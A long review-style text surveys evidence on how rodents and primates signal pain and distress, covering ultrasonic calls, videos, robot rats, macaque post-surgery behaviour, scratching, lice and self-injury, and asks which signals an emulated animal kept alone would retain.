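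Rats in groups also respond to recordings. Sousa (2026), in *Studying Rat Social Behavior in a Seminatural Environment*, describes young rats that lived in same-sex groups in a burrow system while cameras and software tracked them for five days. Recorded 50-kHz calls made them move more, usually towards the loudspeaker, even though they had real companions. But the calls did not clearly lead to wrestling or other play. Recorded 22-kHz calls did not increase movement.

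Rats that approach a loudspeaker playing recorded 50-kHz calls seem to expect another rat. *Social Behavior and Ultrasonic Vocalizations in a Genetic Rat Model* reports that they often keep searching after the calls stop. Mother rats also search when they hear recorded calls from isolated pups, but not when they hear an artificial tone of the same pitch.

A frightened companion gives other cues besides alarm calls. In *Observational Fear Learning in Rats*, Fendt, Gonzalez-Guerrero and Kahl (2021) put rats with a cage mate that had learned to fear a tone. The next day, these rats froze at the tone more than rats that had not met a fearful cage mate. The researchers found no sign that the cage mate's ultrasonic calls were critical, so the rats may have learned mainly from its smell or movements, which a recording of the calls would have left out.

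### Videos of mice in distress

In *Contagious itch can be induced in humans but not in rodents*, mice surrounded by four iPads did not respond to a video of a mouse licking and biting a paw injected with formalin. The 12 mice that saw it showed no more pain behaviour than 12 others that saw a video of a healthy mouse. Langford's mice had stopped responding to a writhing cage mate when an opaque barrier hid it, which suggested that video might work as a substitute.

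To check that mice could see the screens, the researchers put mirrors in the same places. Mice approached the mirrors, quickly backed away and then spent more time in the middle of the enclosure. This shows that they noticed the mirrors, but not that they could recognise a mouse on an iPad. Unlike a video, a reflection also moves when the mouse moves.

*Conformity-like behaviour in mice observing the freezing of other mice* describes a similar failure with fear. Mice watched five-minute videos of their cage mates receiving a shock every two seconds, a shock every ten seconds or no shocks. They were no more likely to keep still when the video showed shocks.

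However, *Indirect exposure to socially defeated conspecifics using recorded video* reports that videos of mice losing fights activated the watchers' stress-hormone system and made them less sensitive to rewards. The results may differ because the researchers measured different things. A video could stress a mouse without making it lick its paw or freeze, so an observer who looked only for copied behaviour would miss the effect. But a hormonal response cannot show that the watcher shared the other mouse's pain.

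These videos may have fallen short partly because they had no smell. *Visual and olfactory signals of conspecifics induce emotional contagion in mice* reports that both the sight and the smell of other mice can spread an emotional state.

### Robot rats

A robot can combine sight and smell with a solid body. Engineers at the Beijing Institute of Technology worked with scientists at the Technical University of Munich to train a robot to imitate rats' social behaviour, according to heise online's *AI training*. BGR's *Robotic Rat With Real Animal Odor Uses AI To Befriend Live Rats* describes a machine with a flexible spine, two front arms, wheels instead of hind legs and the smell of a rat. It uses a camera to detect the living rat.

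*Modulating emotional states of rats through a rat-like robot* (2024) describes a robot that follows a rat and selects how to behave towards it. The paper reports that the robot could interact with a rat continuously for half an hour, and that different patterns of interaction changed the rat's emotional state in different ways. This is the strongest evidence that an artificial companion can affect a rodent through a continuing exchange, although the experiment was about emotion in general, not pain.

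Rats respond socially to other robots too. *Interactive neurorobotics* describes experiments in which rats approached, sniffed, followed and avoided moving robots much as they do other rats. But some of this may be curiosity about anything that moves by itself. *Ethorobotic rats for rodent behavioral research* concludes that nobody has established how much social behaviour an object can elicit from a rat, and that smell is especially hard to reproduce.

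Robots can also stand in for an animal in trouble. The same review describes how Quinn and colleagues replaced the trapped rat with robots in a test of whether rats will free one another. *Robotic animals as new tools in rodent neuroscience research* proposes using robotic mice to study helping. A trapped robot may look as if it needs help without appearing to be in pain.

### When the companion reacts

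A live companion reacts to the animal beside it, and its reaction can change how much distress that animal shows. In *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats*, shocked rats froze more if the rat watching them had been shocked before, although the current shocks were the same. The difference appeared after the second shock, by which time the experienced watchers were already freezing. The watchers' fear probably made the shocked rats freeze more.

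Live companions may also join in the calling. In *Relaying Aversive Ultrasonic Alarm Calls Depends on Previous Experience*, both rats called at once most often when the watching rat had felt shocks before and a tone warned of each new shock. In one pair, overlapping 22-kHz calls made up almost 30% of the calling episodes. Each group had only four pairs, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

Most of the artificial companions could not do anything similar.

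| Stand-in | What it supplied | Did it react to the animal? | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound from a pinched mouse | Sound | No | Mice were more sensitive to touch on days 1 and 3 |
| Rat squeaks with another rat's bedding | Sound and smell | No | Previously shocked rats froze and gave 22-kHz calls |
| 22-kHz calls | Sound | No | Heart rate fell briefly, but rats froze no more than they did to a control sound |
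| 50-kHz calls | Sound | No | Rats approached and called back, and their heart rate rose |
| Video of a mouse in pain or receiving shocks | Sight | No | Mice did not copy the behaviour |
| Video of a mouse losing a fight | Sight | No | The stress-hormone system became more active |
| Mirror | Sight | Yes, but only by reflecting its movements | Mice approached and then backed away |
| Robot rat from Beijing | Sight, smell and a solid body | Yes | Rats' emotional state changed |

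We can't conclude that the robot's reactions caused the different results, because the robot also had a body and a smell, and its makers measured different responses from those measured with the recordings. A fairer test would use the same robot with two rats. It would react normally to the first, then repeat the same movements with the second. Both rats would meet the same body, smell and movements, but the robot would respond only to the first.

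A more important gap for reading pain is that, in most of these experiments, the artificial companion played the animal in distress and the living animal was the bystander. To judge whether an emulated mouse is in pain, an observer needs evidence from the opposite arrangement, in which the injured animal has an artificial companion. Kasai's inflamed mice come closest, since they were in pain while the recording played, but the team measured how their paws responded to touch, not whether the sound of another mouse made them call.

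## Do monkeys and apes call when they are in pain?

Monkeys and apes scream when other animals attack them, and a monkey with a sore limb may cry out if a vet presses on it. It is much less clear whether lasting pain makes them call. Vets judge pain in laboratory primates mainly by how much an animal moves and eats. When researchers filmed 36 macaques before and after surgery, calling was not among the behaviours that changed. Primates also call for help in fights and for companions they have lost, so a distressed call may not be caused by an injury.

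### How vets judge pain in laboratory primates

*Challenges with Assessing and Treating Pain in Research Primates* (Paterson and Turner, 2022) reports a survey of 93 vets, most of whom worked with macaques in the United States. All 86 who answered a question about their methods looked at an animal's general activity, 97% looked at how much it ate, and more than 90% looked at posture, lameness and whether the animal was protecting part of its body. Calls were not among these widely used signs. In their review of the research, Paterson and Turner mention calls mainly as a response to touch, as in the squeeze tests on rats. Such a call can help a vet find the sore spot.

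NC3Rs is a British organisation that works to replace, reduce and refine animal experiments. Its guidance, *Health indicators*, mentions grunts and groans only as sounds that may accompany restlessness and shaking. It adds that such signs may not be specific to pain. NC3Rs staff also helped run a consultation in which researchers, vets and animal technicians chose the best indicators of macaque welfare. The top choices in *Harmonising welfare indicators for non-human primates* include appetite, body weight and self-harm, but no calls. This is only weak evidence that calls are a poor sign of pain, because the consultation was about welfare in general.

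Even the direction of the change in calling is uncertain. Knaebe, Weiss and colleagues (2022), in *The Promise of Behavioral Tracking Systems for Advancing Primate Animal Welfare*, list both more and less calling as possible signs that something is wrong. As with rats, an observer would need a baseline, here for the individual monkey.

### Thirty-six macaques before and after surgery

Descovich, Richmond and colleagues (2019), in *Opportunities for Refinement in Neuroscience*, filmed 36 rhesus macaques that were already due to have operations for brain research in Britain, such as the fitting of a skull implant. Because it would have been unethical to withhold painkillers for the study, the team filmed the monkeys the morning after surgery, when the last dose should have been wearing off, and again 30 or 60 minutes after the next dose. For comparison, they filmed each monkey on a day before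 the operation and on the day of the operation, once it could move around normally. They scored 20 minutes of behaviour from each recording.

Three behaviours came closest to tracking pain. Monkeys were most likely to tighten their lips and to chew when they weren't eating, and least likely to run, on the morning after surgery, before they got the painkiller. The table shows the estimated chance that a monkey did each of these things at least once in a recording, with climbing added for comparison.

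| Behaviour | Before surgery | Day of surgery | Next morning, before painkiller | Next morning, after painkiller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightening the lips | 34% | 43% | 80% | 69% |
| Chewing without food | 63% | 76% | 93% | 75% |
| Running | 47% | 13% | 8% | 15% |
| Climbing | 89% | 18% | 25% | 48% |

Lip tightening looks like a useful sign of pain if the comparison is with healthy monkeys, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 (80% divided by 34%). But the monkeys had been through anaesthesia and surgery in between, which can make an animal feel ill without hurting it. If the comparison is with the same monkeys after a painkiller, the ratio falls to about 1.2, and the difference could have been chance. The other two behaviours did not change significantly after the painkiller either, and the severity of the operation did not affect any of the three. Either the painkillers did not work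 well enough, or these behaviours reflect something besides pain.

Descovich and colleagues also counted calls when they analysed the faces of 29 of the monkeys in detail. They do not list calls among the behaviours that changed significantly, either in how many monkeys called or in how often they called. However, they counted all types of call together, so an increase in groans could have cancelled out a decrease in friendly calls. Most of the monkeys were also alone in a recovery cage next to their home enclosure. They could hear their cage mates and see a little of them, so they may have been calling to them in every recording, including the one before surgery.

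The monkeys varied widely. For example, females climbed more than males, and males half-closed their eyes for longer. The team trained a statistical model on the behaviour of 18 monkeys and used it to sort recordings of nine others into the four periods. On average, the model correctly identified the recordings made before the painkiller 26% of the time, when guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Differences in temperament, in the operations and in how well the drugs worked could have contributed. Descovich and colleagues also failed to find several signs that earlier guidelines had proposed, and suggest that those signs may have come from people's impressions instead of controlled research.

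### Do macaques hide their pain?

Experiments have found that sick macaques show fewer signs of illness when a person is watching, but they did not test whether macaques do the same in front of other monkeys. Many vets and researchers believe that macaques hide pain. Knaebe and colleagues call them "notorious" for masking illness and injury, and suggest that they may be concealing weakness from their group, predators or both, but nobody has established that they are trying to conceal anything.

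The main evidence comes from an experiment with 22 critically ill, individually caged rhesus macaques. Researchers filmed them before, during and after a visit of two to five minutes by a vet. Seven became so ill that vets later put them down. Before the visit, with nobody in the room, these seven spent 79% of their time hunched, lying down, moving with difficulty or dropping food. This fell to 25% while the vet was there. For the 15 survivors, the figure fell from 33% to zero. Both groups still showed fewer of these signs in the 15 minutes after the vet left than they had before the visit.

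A vet who relied on the visit alone would have thought all the survivors looked well. But the survivors also drank less while the vet was there, and drinking doesn't reveal weakness. So they may just have stopped what they were doing to watch someone who might be about to handle them. Many of these monkeys had gut infections or severe dehydration, so the experiment also shows what happens to signs of illness in general, rather than pain specifically.

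Pinho, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Postoperative pain behaviours in rabbits following orthopaedic surgery*, ran a similar test on animals with a known source of pain. They filmed 28 rabbits before and after surgery to remove a centimetre of bone from a front leg. Each time, they filmed for five minutes with nobody in the room, then five more with a researcher the rabbits knew sitting in front of the cage.

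Before surgery, the typical rabbit explored for 40 seconds when alone but for only three when the researcher was there. An hour after surgery, the rabbits flinched less in front of her and spent less time holding up the injured leg. Her presence therefore made healthy rabbits look worse and injured rabbits look better. However, the rabbits were always alone in the first recording, so the passage of time might explain some of the difference, and most of them did not hold up the leg in either recording.

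Neither experiment varied which other animals were present, so neither can show whether a monkey hides pain from its group. Some indirect evidence suggests that monkeys don't hide everything. Paterson, O'Malley and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of a cynomolgus macaque grimace scale*, filmed 43 cynomolgus macaques with their cage mates and no people in the room. The study mainly aimed to develop a way to score pain from the face and posture, which also works for an animal with no companion. After surgery, the monkeys sat hunched or attended to their wounds and fur more than before, in view of their cage mates. But these monkeys were only about two years old and lived mostly in pairs. An adult male surrounded by rivals might have more reason to hide an injury. A direct test would film injured monkeys without people present, first with a trusted companion and then with a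 rival.

The presence of human observers is an easier problem to solve. Paterson and Turner recommend watching primates indirectly, for example by video. In their survey, 91% of vets assessed pain by direct observation and only 34% used indirect methods. An emulated macaque would see a human observer only if its builders put one in its world.

### Screams that recruit help

If showing pain brings help, evolution could favour animals that show it. Descovich and colleagues raise this possibility for primates but note that the evidence is limited. The clearest examples of primates calling for help are the screams of victims in fights. Biologists call these recruitment screams because they can bring relatives or allies to help.

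Rhesus macaques give different screams in different kinds of fight. In 1984, Sarah Gouzoules, Harold Gouzoules and Peter Marler described how the screams of young macaques on Cayo Santiago, an island off Puerto Rico, varied with the opponent's rank and with whether there was physical contact. Mothers responded to recordings of their offspring's screams without seeing a fight. A listener can therefore learn something about an attack from a scream, including whether there was physical contact, but contact doesn't always cause injury.

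Chimpanzees also adjust their screams to the audience. In a 2007 study of wild chimpanzees in Uganda's Budongo Forest, Katie Slocombe and Klaus Zuberbühler found that victims of severe attacks, such as beatings, gave longer and higher-pitched screams than victims of mild ones. But when a nearby chimpanzee ranked at least as high as the attacker, victims of severe attacks screamed as if the attack were even worse than it was. Such a listener is the most useful to recruit because it has the best chance of stopping the attacker.

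This audience effect changed how the screams sounded, whereas the one in rats changed the number of calls. Someone who judged a chimpanzee's pain from its scream alone would overestimate the pain when a powerful ally was near. The finding does not show that a chimpanzee attacked with no potential ally nearby would stay silent. Slocombe and Zuberbühler could not choose who was present at each fight, so something else about those fights might have affected the screams.

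Distress calls can affect the animals that hear them. Knaebe and colleagues cite studies in which the noses of rhesus macaques and chimpanzees cooled when the animals heard others in distress. But they caution that different emotions, such as excitement and anxiety, can produce similar physical changes. A cooler nose would suggest that the call had affected the listener, but not show that the caller was hurt.

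### Calls for missing companions

Primates also call when they lose sight of their group. A young rhesus macaque separated from its mother gives a clear, drawn-out call known as a coo, which helps her find it. As with rats, a monkey isolated so that researchers can listen for signs of pain may therefore call because it is alone rather than because it is in pain.

Experiments published by Ned Kalin and Steven Shelton in 1989 show how much the calls of infant rhesus macaques depend on the situation. The infants cooed often when they were alone in a cage. When a person stood nearby without looking at them, they tended to freeze and called less. When the person stared at them, they often barked or made threats. The calls changed without any injury, so an observer who treated cooing as a sign of pain would have wrongly concluded that the infants were in less pain when a stranger appeared.

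Kalin and Shelton also gave some of the infants morphine, which reduced their cooing. Naloxone, which blocks the effects of morphine and of the body's own opioids, increased it. The painkiller check can therefore mislead in another way, because a monkey that stops calling after morphine may have been lonely rather than in pain. A local anaesthetic would be a better test, because numbing a wound should not make a monkey less lonely.

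Descovich and colleagues filmed each monkey in the same place before and after surgery, apart from its cage mates both times. This design offers another way to distinguish calls caused by pain from calls caused by separation. Separation alone should have caused about as much calling in both recordings, unless surgery made the monkey miss its companions more. If the team had counted coos and groans separately, an increase only in groans would have been more informative than a change in the total.

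### Withdrawing from cage mates, or seeking them out

Some signs of pain in primates are social rather than vocal, so an observer can't check for them in an animal that lives alone. NC3Rs' guidance says that a macaque in pain may avoid other macaques, and that its cage mates may pay it more attention. Paterson and Turner also suggest checking whether a primate grooms, huddles and plays with others as much as usual.

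Macaques do not always withdraw, however. The young cynomolgus macaques that Paterson and colleagues filmed spent more time embracing and huddling after surgery than before it, and the difference was still detectable a day later. They did this more when their faces and posture suggested more pain, but the correlation was weak (0.23). The team's list of behaviours did not include calls, so the study cannot show whether the monkeys also called to one another.

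Paterson and colleagues suggest that huddling gives macaques comfort and security. Huddling also keeps them warm, and the monkeys may have been cold after the anaesthetic, so it may not have been a response to pain. Nearly all their cage mates had had the same operation, which makes it hard to tell who was seeking comfort from whom. Putting one injured monkey with a healthy companion and recording which of them approached the other would help to answer this.

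Pain may lead monkeys to avoid companions in some circumstances and huddle with them in others. A sore monkey might keep away from a rough or dominant group member but sit close to a familiar, gentle one. If so, the useful sign is a change in how the monkey behaves towards a particular companion, and an observer would need to know their relationship to interpret it.

A monkey may also be withdrawn for reasons other than pain. *Depressive-like behavioral response of adult male rhesus monkeys* describes observations at a primate centre in California, where staff recorded a monkey as withdrawn if it sat hunched with its eyes open, doing nothing else, for at least 30 seconds. The researchers studied this posture as a sign of something like depression, but it closely resembles the hunched posture that vets look for after surgery.

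Vets and laboratories often keep a macaque apart for 24 hours after an operation, partly to stop companions from interfering with the wound. During that time, no one can see whether the animal would avoid its cage mates or huddle with them. Paterson and colleagues saw no macaques picking at a companion's wounds, and they suggest laboratories reconsider whether the separation is worth it.

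## What does scratching show about a primate's welfare?

Monkeys and apes scratch and groom themselves more when they are anxious, and drugs that raise or lower anxiety also raise or lower scratching. But the animals also scratch because of lice, because a neighbour has just scratched, and perhaps because they are excited. Pain may increase scratching too, but a higher rate alone cannot show that an animal is in pain.

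### Why scratching counts as a sign of anxiety

Scratching, self-grooming and self-touching are forms of self-directed behaviour. Researchers link them to anxiety through the older idea of a displacement activity, which is an ordinary action that seems irrelevant to the situation in which an animal performs it. Troisi (2002), in *Displacement Activities as a Behavioral Measure of Stress in Nonhuman Primates*, gives the example of a male stickleback that stops courting a female to fan water through a nest with no developing eggs. He is most likely to do this when he is equally inclined to attack her and to court her.

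Most displacement activities in primates involve care of the body. Female long-tailed macaques, for example, groom themselves more when they are within a metre of the dominant male. They tend to approach him to groom him or sit against him, but he sometimes attacks females who come close.

Nobody is sure how such a conflict leads to a scratch. Stress may change blood flow and sweating in the skin, which would make it itch. The brain may also trigger the behaviour directly, since rats groom themselves much more after an injection of stress hormones into the brain. *A modest proposal* (Maestripieri, Schino and colleagues, 1992) suggests that self-directed behaviour might reduce distress by taking the animal's attention off something unpleasant.

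An anxious scratch usually looks like any other, so an observer has to judge from the circumstances whether the animal is anxious. Chimpanzees are a partial exception, because rough scratching, which moves the whole arm, accompanies tension more reliably than gentle scratching with the fingers.

### Drugs that raise and lower scratching

Drug experiments provide the most direct evidence. In *Primate displacement activities as an ethopharmacological model of anxiety*, Schino, Perretta and Taglioni (1996) tested seven male long-tailed macaques that lived in social groups. They injected each monkey with lorazepam, which reduces anxiety, at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25 milligrams per kilogram. At other times, they gave each monkey FG 7142, which acts on the same receptors but causes anxiety, at 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 milligrams per kilogram. The monkeys scratched, groomed and shook themselves less after lorazepam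 and more after FG 7142, and higher doses had larger effects.

Drowsiness probably does not explain why lorazepam reduced scratching, because at these doses the monkeys looked around at their companions as much as before and reacted just as fearfully to dominant males. But both behaviours increased after FG 7142, so they also reflect anxiety, and one might expect a drug that reduces anxiety to reduce them too. Troisi concludes that self-directed behaviour is the more sensitive measure. Alternatively, lorazepam may reduce scratching partly through some effect other than reducing anxiety.

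Other experiments support the same conclusion. The first three in the table come from Troisi's review, and the last is by Major, Kelly and colleagues, who used the same doses of FG 7142 as Schino's team.

| Drug | Monkeys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lorazepam (reduces anxiety) | Female long-tailed macaques | Less scratching, especially in low-ranking females |
| Midazolam (reduces anxiety) | Infant rhesus macaques | Less scratching |
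| Beta-CCE (causes anxiety) | Infant rhesus macaques | More scratching and more contact with the mother |
| FG 7142 (causes anxiety) | 16 adult male rhesus macaques | More scratching and yawning, but no change in self-grooming |

The anxiety-causing drugs also produce a bodily stress response. Insel, Ninan and colleagues, in *A Benzodiazepine Receptor—Mediated Model of Anxiety*, gave rhesus macaques 50 to 500 micrograms of beta-CCE per kilogram. The monkeys became agitated, and their heart rate, blood pressure and levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose. None of this happened when the monkeys received diazepam (Valium) first.

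### Fights and other social threats

Long-tailed macaques and olive baboons scratch far more after a fight, whether they were the victim or the aggressor. Maestripieri and colleagues reject the explanation that victims are simply scratching at bites and ruffled fur, because victims stop sooner if the opponents make up, even with a brief friendly touch that could not heal a bite. This argument is good but not conclusive, since monkeys may reconcile more readily after mild fights, and friendly contact may itself ease pain, as a day of company seemed to do for some injured mice. The aggressor's scratching is harder to attribute to wounds.

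How much a monkey scratches also depends on what it stands to lose. Troisi describes a study in which long-tailed macaques scratched more after an unreconciled fight with a friend than after one with another group member. In *Maternal anxiety in rhesus macaques*, Maestripieri (1993) found that mothers scratched more, even without being hurt, when they and their infants were near the adult male or higher-ranking females.

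Chimpanzees provide the clearest evidence that scratching can depend on company. Baker and Aureli (1997), in *Behavioral indicators of anxiety*, observed captive chimpanzees when neighbouring groups were noisy. Such noise often comes before fights within a group. Chimpanzees that lived in groups did more rough scratching during noisy periods, while chimpanzees caged alone, which had no group members to attack them, showed no increase in self-directed behaviour. A chimpanzee that lives alone may therefore scratch little because it has no companions to fear, so a low rate of scratching is not evidence that nothing else is wrong.

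### Frustration or excitement?

Apes also scratch when a task goes badly. Laméris, Verspeek and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Self-Directed Behaviours and Their Association with Emotional Arousal*, watched eight bonobos at a Belgian zoo work on touchscreens. The bonobos got a biscuit for a correct answer, but no biscuit and a longer wait for a wrong one. They did more nose wiping and rough scratching after wrong answers. Earlier studies found that chimpanzees showed more self-directed behaviour as tasks became harder, and that an orangutan did so when the delay between trials grew.

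But in one of the two bonobo tasks, gentle scratching increased after correct answers, which Laméris and colleagues suggest may reflect positive excitement. A bonobo has less time to scratch while collecting a biscuit, which might explain part of the difference in rough scratching but cannot explain the increase in gentle scratching.

Anxiety explains scratching less well in marmosets. Neal and Caine (2016), in *Scratching under positive and negative arousal in common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)*, note that a few primate studies have found no change in scratching in situations that should cause anxiety. Adriaense, Šlipogor and colleagues (2021), in *Watching others in a positive state does not induce optimism bias*, showed marmosets a bowl of banana, a large rubber spider or an empty box while a partner watched their reactions. The researchers expected scratching to increase after the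 spider, but it increased after the banana. The marmosets may have been excited, or they may have been frustrated, since other behaviour in the experiment suggested competition over the food.

Adriaense and colleagues also cite evidence that scratching goes with a negative mood in capuchin monkeys. Researchers trained the capuchins to expect a reward from one cue and not from another, then showed them an intermediate cue. The monkeys that scratched most in daily life were the least likely to respond to it as if it signalled a reward. Scratching may therefore reflect different states in different species, so a rate that suggests anxiety in a macaque may not do so in a marmoset.

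### Lice as a rival explanation

Most research on primate scratching has focused on social life and paid little attention to parasites. *Scratch that itch* (Duboscq, Romano and colleagues, 2016) compared lice, social life and weather as explanations for scratching in 20 adult female Japanese macaques on the islet of Kōjima. Between January and November 2014, the researchers made 1,265 observations of 15 minutes each. They estimated how many lice each female had by counting how often she or a companion picked something out of her fur and ate it, because 98.9% of these gestures remove a louse egg.

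The team then compared seven statistical models, each with a different set of explanatory variables. The method gives each model a weight, which is its share of the total support, and penalises models that use more variables.

| Model | Weight for scratching | Weight for self-grooming |
|---|---|---|
| Lice only | 0.63 | Close to 0 |
| Weather and season only | 0.09 | Close to 0 |
| Social factors only, including rank, grooming and aggression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
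| Lice and social factors | 0.09 | 0.82 |

Females with more lice were more likely to scratch but less likely to groom themselves, perhaps because self-grooming removes louse eggs before they hatch. Low-ranking females and those with more female neighbours groomed themselves more, which fits the anxiety explanation.

For scratching, these weights make the case against anxiety look stronger than it is. The social model fitted the data slightly better than the lice model but was penalized more because it used eight variables instead of one. A social model with only two or three variables might have done better. The estimated effect of lice was also imprecise, with a margin of error that extended almost to no effect. And the analysis recorded only whether a female scratched at all in 15 minutes, so ten scratches after a fight counted the same as one.

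In a published comment, *When do you scratch that itch?*, Norscia and Palagi (2017) mainly objected that a monthly average of lice cannot explain why scratching increases within minutes of a fight, because the number of lice does not suddenly change. In their view, lice may largely determine how often a monkey usually scratches, while fights cause short rises above that rate.

In their reply, *One step at a time in investigating relationships between self-directed behaviours*, Duboscq, Romano and colleagues (2017) agreed that different causes may act over different periods and stressed that their study was correlational. But they suggested that lice might become more active if something disturbs the fur, which could make a monkey itch within minutes or even seconds. They admitted they had no information on whether this happens around the time of a fight.

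Norscia and Palagi have the stronger case on short rises in scratching. The drug experiments also support their view, since lorazepam does not remove lice, although it might make a monkey less bothered by them. Researchers could test this directly by treating a group for lice and seeing whether its members still scratched more after fights. For long-term averages, the case made by Duboscq and colleagues is stronger. If one monkey scratches twice as much as another over a month, the difference may come from lice, which a simulated world would lack unless its builders added them.

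Long-term stress weakens the immune system, so an anxious monkey may carry more parasites, such as lice, and itch more.

### Why researchers should count each behaviour separately

Many studies combine several self-directed behaviours into a single measure. *Pacing behaviour in laboratory macaques is an unreliable indicator of acute stress*, for example, combined scratching, body shaking and self-grooming to check whether aggressive encounters had been stressful.

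A combined count of scratching and self-grooming can hide changes in either one. On Kōjima, lice had opposite effects on the two behaviours, and FG 7142 increased scratching but not self-grooming in Major's rhesus macaques. *The Impact of Cognitive Testing on the Welfare of Group Housed Primates* (Whitehouse, Micheletta and colleagues, 2013) reports the reverse in a group of five crested macaques at a British zoo. They groomed themselves about 7.3 times an hour on days when researchers tested three of them on a touchscreen and 5.6 times on other days, but their scratching did not clearly change. An observer who counted only scratches would have missed the difference. It is uncertain whether the extra grooming meant that testing was stressful, since the three took part voluntarily.

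### How other monkeys respond to a scratch

Scratching is easy to see, so other monkeys could use it to judge how an animal is likely to behave. Whitehouse, Micheletta and Waller tested this in *Stress behaviours buffer macaques from aggression* (2017) with 45 free-ranging rhesus macaques on the island of Cayo Santiago. They followed each monkey for 30 minutes at a time and recorded its scratches and how other monkeys then treated it.

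An interaction was less likely to be aggressive, and more likely to be friendly, if the monkey receiving it had scratched beforehand. Allowing for rank and friendship, the odds of aggression were about 70% lower, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 90%. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that a stressed monkey may be risky to attack because it is unpredictable, or may already be too weak to need attacking. They caution that other monkeys may have been responding to something subtler than the scratch.

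Even if other monkeys respond to scratching, it may be a cue they have learned to read rather than a signal that evolved to influence them. The macaques scratched more when higher-ranking monkeys were near. This could be an audience effect, since those monkeys are the most worth placating, or it could equally be anxiety, since they are also the most dangerous. The total number of monkeys nearby explained little about how much they scratched. Whitehouse and colleagues found little evidence that monkeys direct their scratching at anyone.

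Chimpanzees may sometimes scratch deliberately, to communicate. Maestripieri and colleagues recount Jane Goodall's description of mothers that stop on a low branch, glance at their infant and scratch slowly and vigorously. The infant then hurries to cling on for the descent. They also cite experiments in which monkeys scratched more when scratching was followed by food, which shows some voluntary control. But they considered the evidence for communication weak overall.

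### Scratching that spreads

Seeing another monkey scratch can also make a monkey scratch. *Observing Conspecifics Scratching Induces a Contagion of Scratching in Japanese Monkeys* (Nakayama, 2004) showed this in an experiment where monkeys watched a stranger. Feneran, O'Donnell and colleagues found that rhesus macaques housed in pairs scratched more in the minute after their cage mate scratched.

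Scratching is also contagious outside the laboratory. *Yawning and scratching contagion in wild spider monkeys (Ateles geoffroyi)* reports that, in a group of 49, monkeys that saw another monkey scratch were more likely to scratch within three minutes than those that did not. Kinship and friendship made no difference. In orangutans, by contrast, scratching spread during tense situations and mainly between animals with weak relationships, according to *Low relationship quality predicts scratch contagion during tense situations in orangutans*.

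These results do not show that the second animal shares the first one's feelings. People often scratch when they see someone else do it, even if they aren't upset. Outside controlled experiments, two monkeys sitting close together may both be reacting to the same threat. A monkey may scratch because its neighbour did, so an observer should note which one scratched first.

### Can scratching reveal pain?

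The clearest link between self-directed behaviour and pain in primates is attention to a wound, which increased in young cynomolgus macaques after surgery. The location of the behaviour matters more than its rate. A monkey that repeatedly touches or licks a fresh incision is probably bothered by something there, since anxiety would not obviously lead it to choose that spot.

But the wound may itch rather than hurt. Duboscq and colleagues note that some nerve fibres, called C fibres, carry both pain and itch signals. Researchers usually measure itch in mice and rats by counting scratches, according to *The Spino-Parabrachial Pathway for Itch*. Scratch counts therefore cannot specifically measure pain.

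Whether pain should raise or lower the scratching rate is unclear. Pain might make a monkey anxious and lead it to scratch more, but a monkey with a sore shoulder might scratch less because moving its arm hurts. Healthy monkeys also scratch at widely different rates. The females on Kōjima averaged between 3.7 and 11 scratches an hour, so a rate of nine would be more than double the normal level for one female and below normal for another. Even a rise above an animal's own baseline could come from a new cage mate, a dominant neighbour or warmer weather.

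Drugs can narrow down the cause of scratching, but each has limits. Morphine and similar painkillers can themselves cause itching, so a monkey may keep scratching after its pain has gone. A local anaesthetic can show whether the cause lies in the numbed skin, but it blocks itch as well as pain. An anti-anxiety drug may reduce scratching even if pain was what made the monkey anxious. To separate pain from itch, an observer needs other signs, such as a limp or a flinch when someone touches the spot.

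### Self-injury in monkeys housed alone

Healthy monkeys scratch many times a day without harm, but some captive monkeys bite themselves badly enough to cause wounds. Major and colleagues report that about 5–15% of individually housed macaques wound themselves, and that the figure varies between research facilities.

A major risk factor for self-injury is being permanently removed from a stable social group and caged alone at an early age. Monkeys that have spent longer alone or had a larger number of minor veterinary procedures are also at higher risk. These are correlations, and the link with procedures may arise partly because monkeys that injure themselves need more treatment.

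Anxiety explains some self-injury but not all of it. In Major's experiment, 16 rhesus macaques received FG 7142, and ten of them had a record of wounding themselves. All 16 scratched more, but only five bit themselves more, all from the group with a record of wounding. In an earlier study by the same laboratory, diazepam reduced self-biting and wounding in half of the monkeys treated. Heart rate falls just after a monkey bites itself, so biting may be a way of calming down. An observer who sees such a monkey biting its arm cannot assume that the arm already hurt, although a bite that breaks the skin probably does hurt.

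It can be hard to tell self-injury from a reaction to pain. *Use of low-dose chlorpromazine in conjunction with environmental enrichment* (Taylor, Bass and Flory, 2005) describes a seven-year-old rhesus macaque that pawed at and chewed her left cheek after leaving quarantine. A sore tooth might have caused the same behaviour, but her carers had also seen her behave repetitively, and the team judged that she was injuring herself. They gave her low doses of chlorpromazine, an antipsychotic drug, and made her surroundings more stimulating. The behaviour stopped and her wounds healed within 35 days. Because she received both treatments together, it is unclear which of them helped.

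## Which signals remain when an emulated animal is kept alone?

An emulated rat or mouse living alone would probably still squeak when pinched, and an emulated monkey would still scratch. A rat would probably give fewer long 22-kHz calls in some situations. A mouse would make almost no courtship calls, and no cage mate could pick up its pain. These are inferences from living animals. In experiments, living rodents that spend weeks alone often become more anxious and more sensitive to pain, which suggests that solitude would also be bad for an emulated rodent.

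### From an injury to a listener

Suppose that someone pinches the tail of an emulated rat. Several things have to happen before another rat can respond to its call:

1. Injury input: the simulated tail registers the pressure, and an interface activates the matching nociceptors.
2. Inner state: the brain model enters the state that goes with pain or fear in a living rat.
3. Detection of an audience: the rat smells, hears or sees another rat.
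4. Motor command: the brainstem sends signals to the muscles of the chest and larynx.
5. Vocal organ: the larynx turns those signals into a squeak or a whistle.
6. Sound in the world: the simulated air carries the call.
7. Receiver: another rat hears the call and reacts to it.

A perfect model of a rat's brain supplies the inner state and the motor command, but not skin, a larynx, air or a second rat. Even if builders add the skin, larynx and air, a rat kept alone may never start calling because it detects no audience. If it does call, a person can still record the sound, but no other rat will answer, come closer or groom it.

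Living rats call less near a cat when they are alone than when they are with other rats, so a faithful emulation of a lone rat should also call less. A more accurate brain model would not make it call more.

Some signs of pain, such as a limp or a rat's squeak at a shock, need no audience. *Pain* lists odours, movements and facial expressions alongside calls as ways animals communicate pain, and these signals require different features in the simulated body. To send an odour that sensitises a bystander, for example, the body would have to release chemicals that nobody has yet identified.

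### Why ultrasonic calls need their own model

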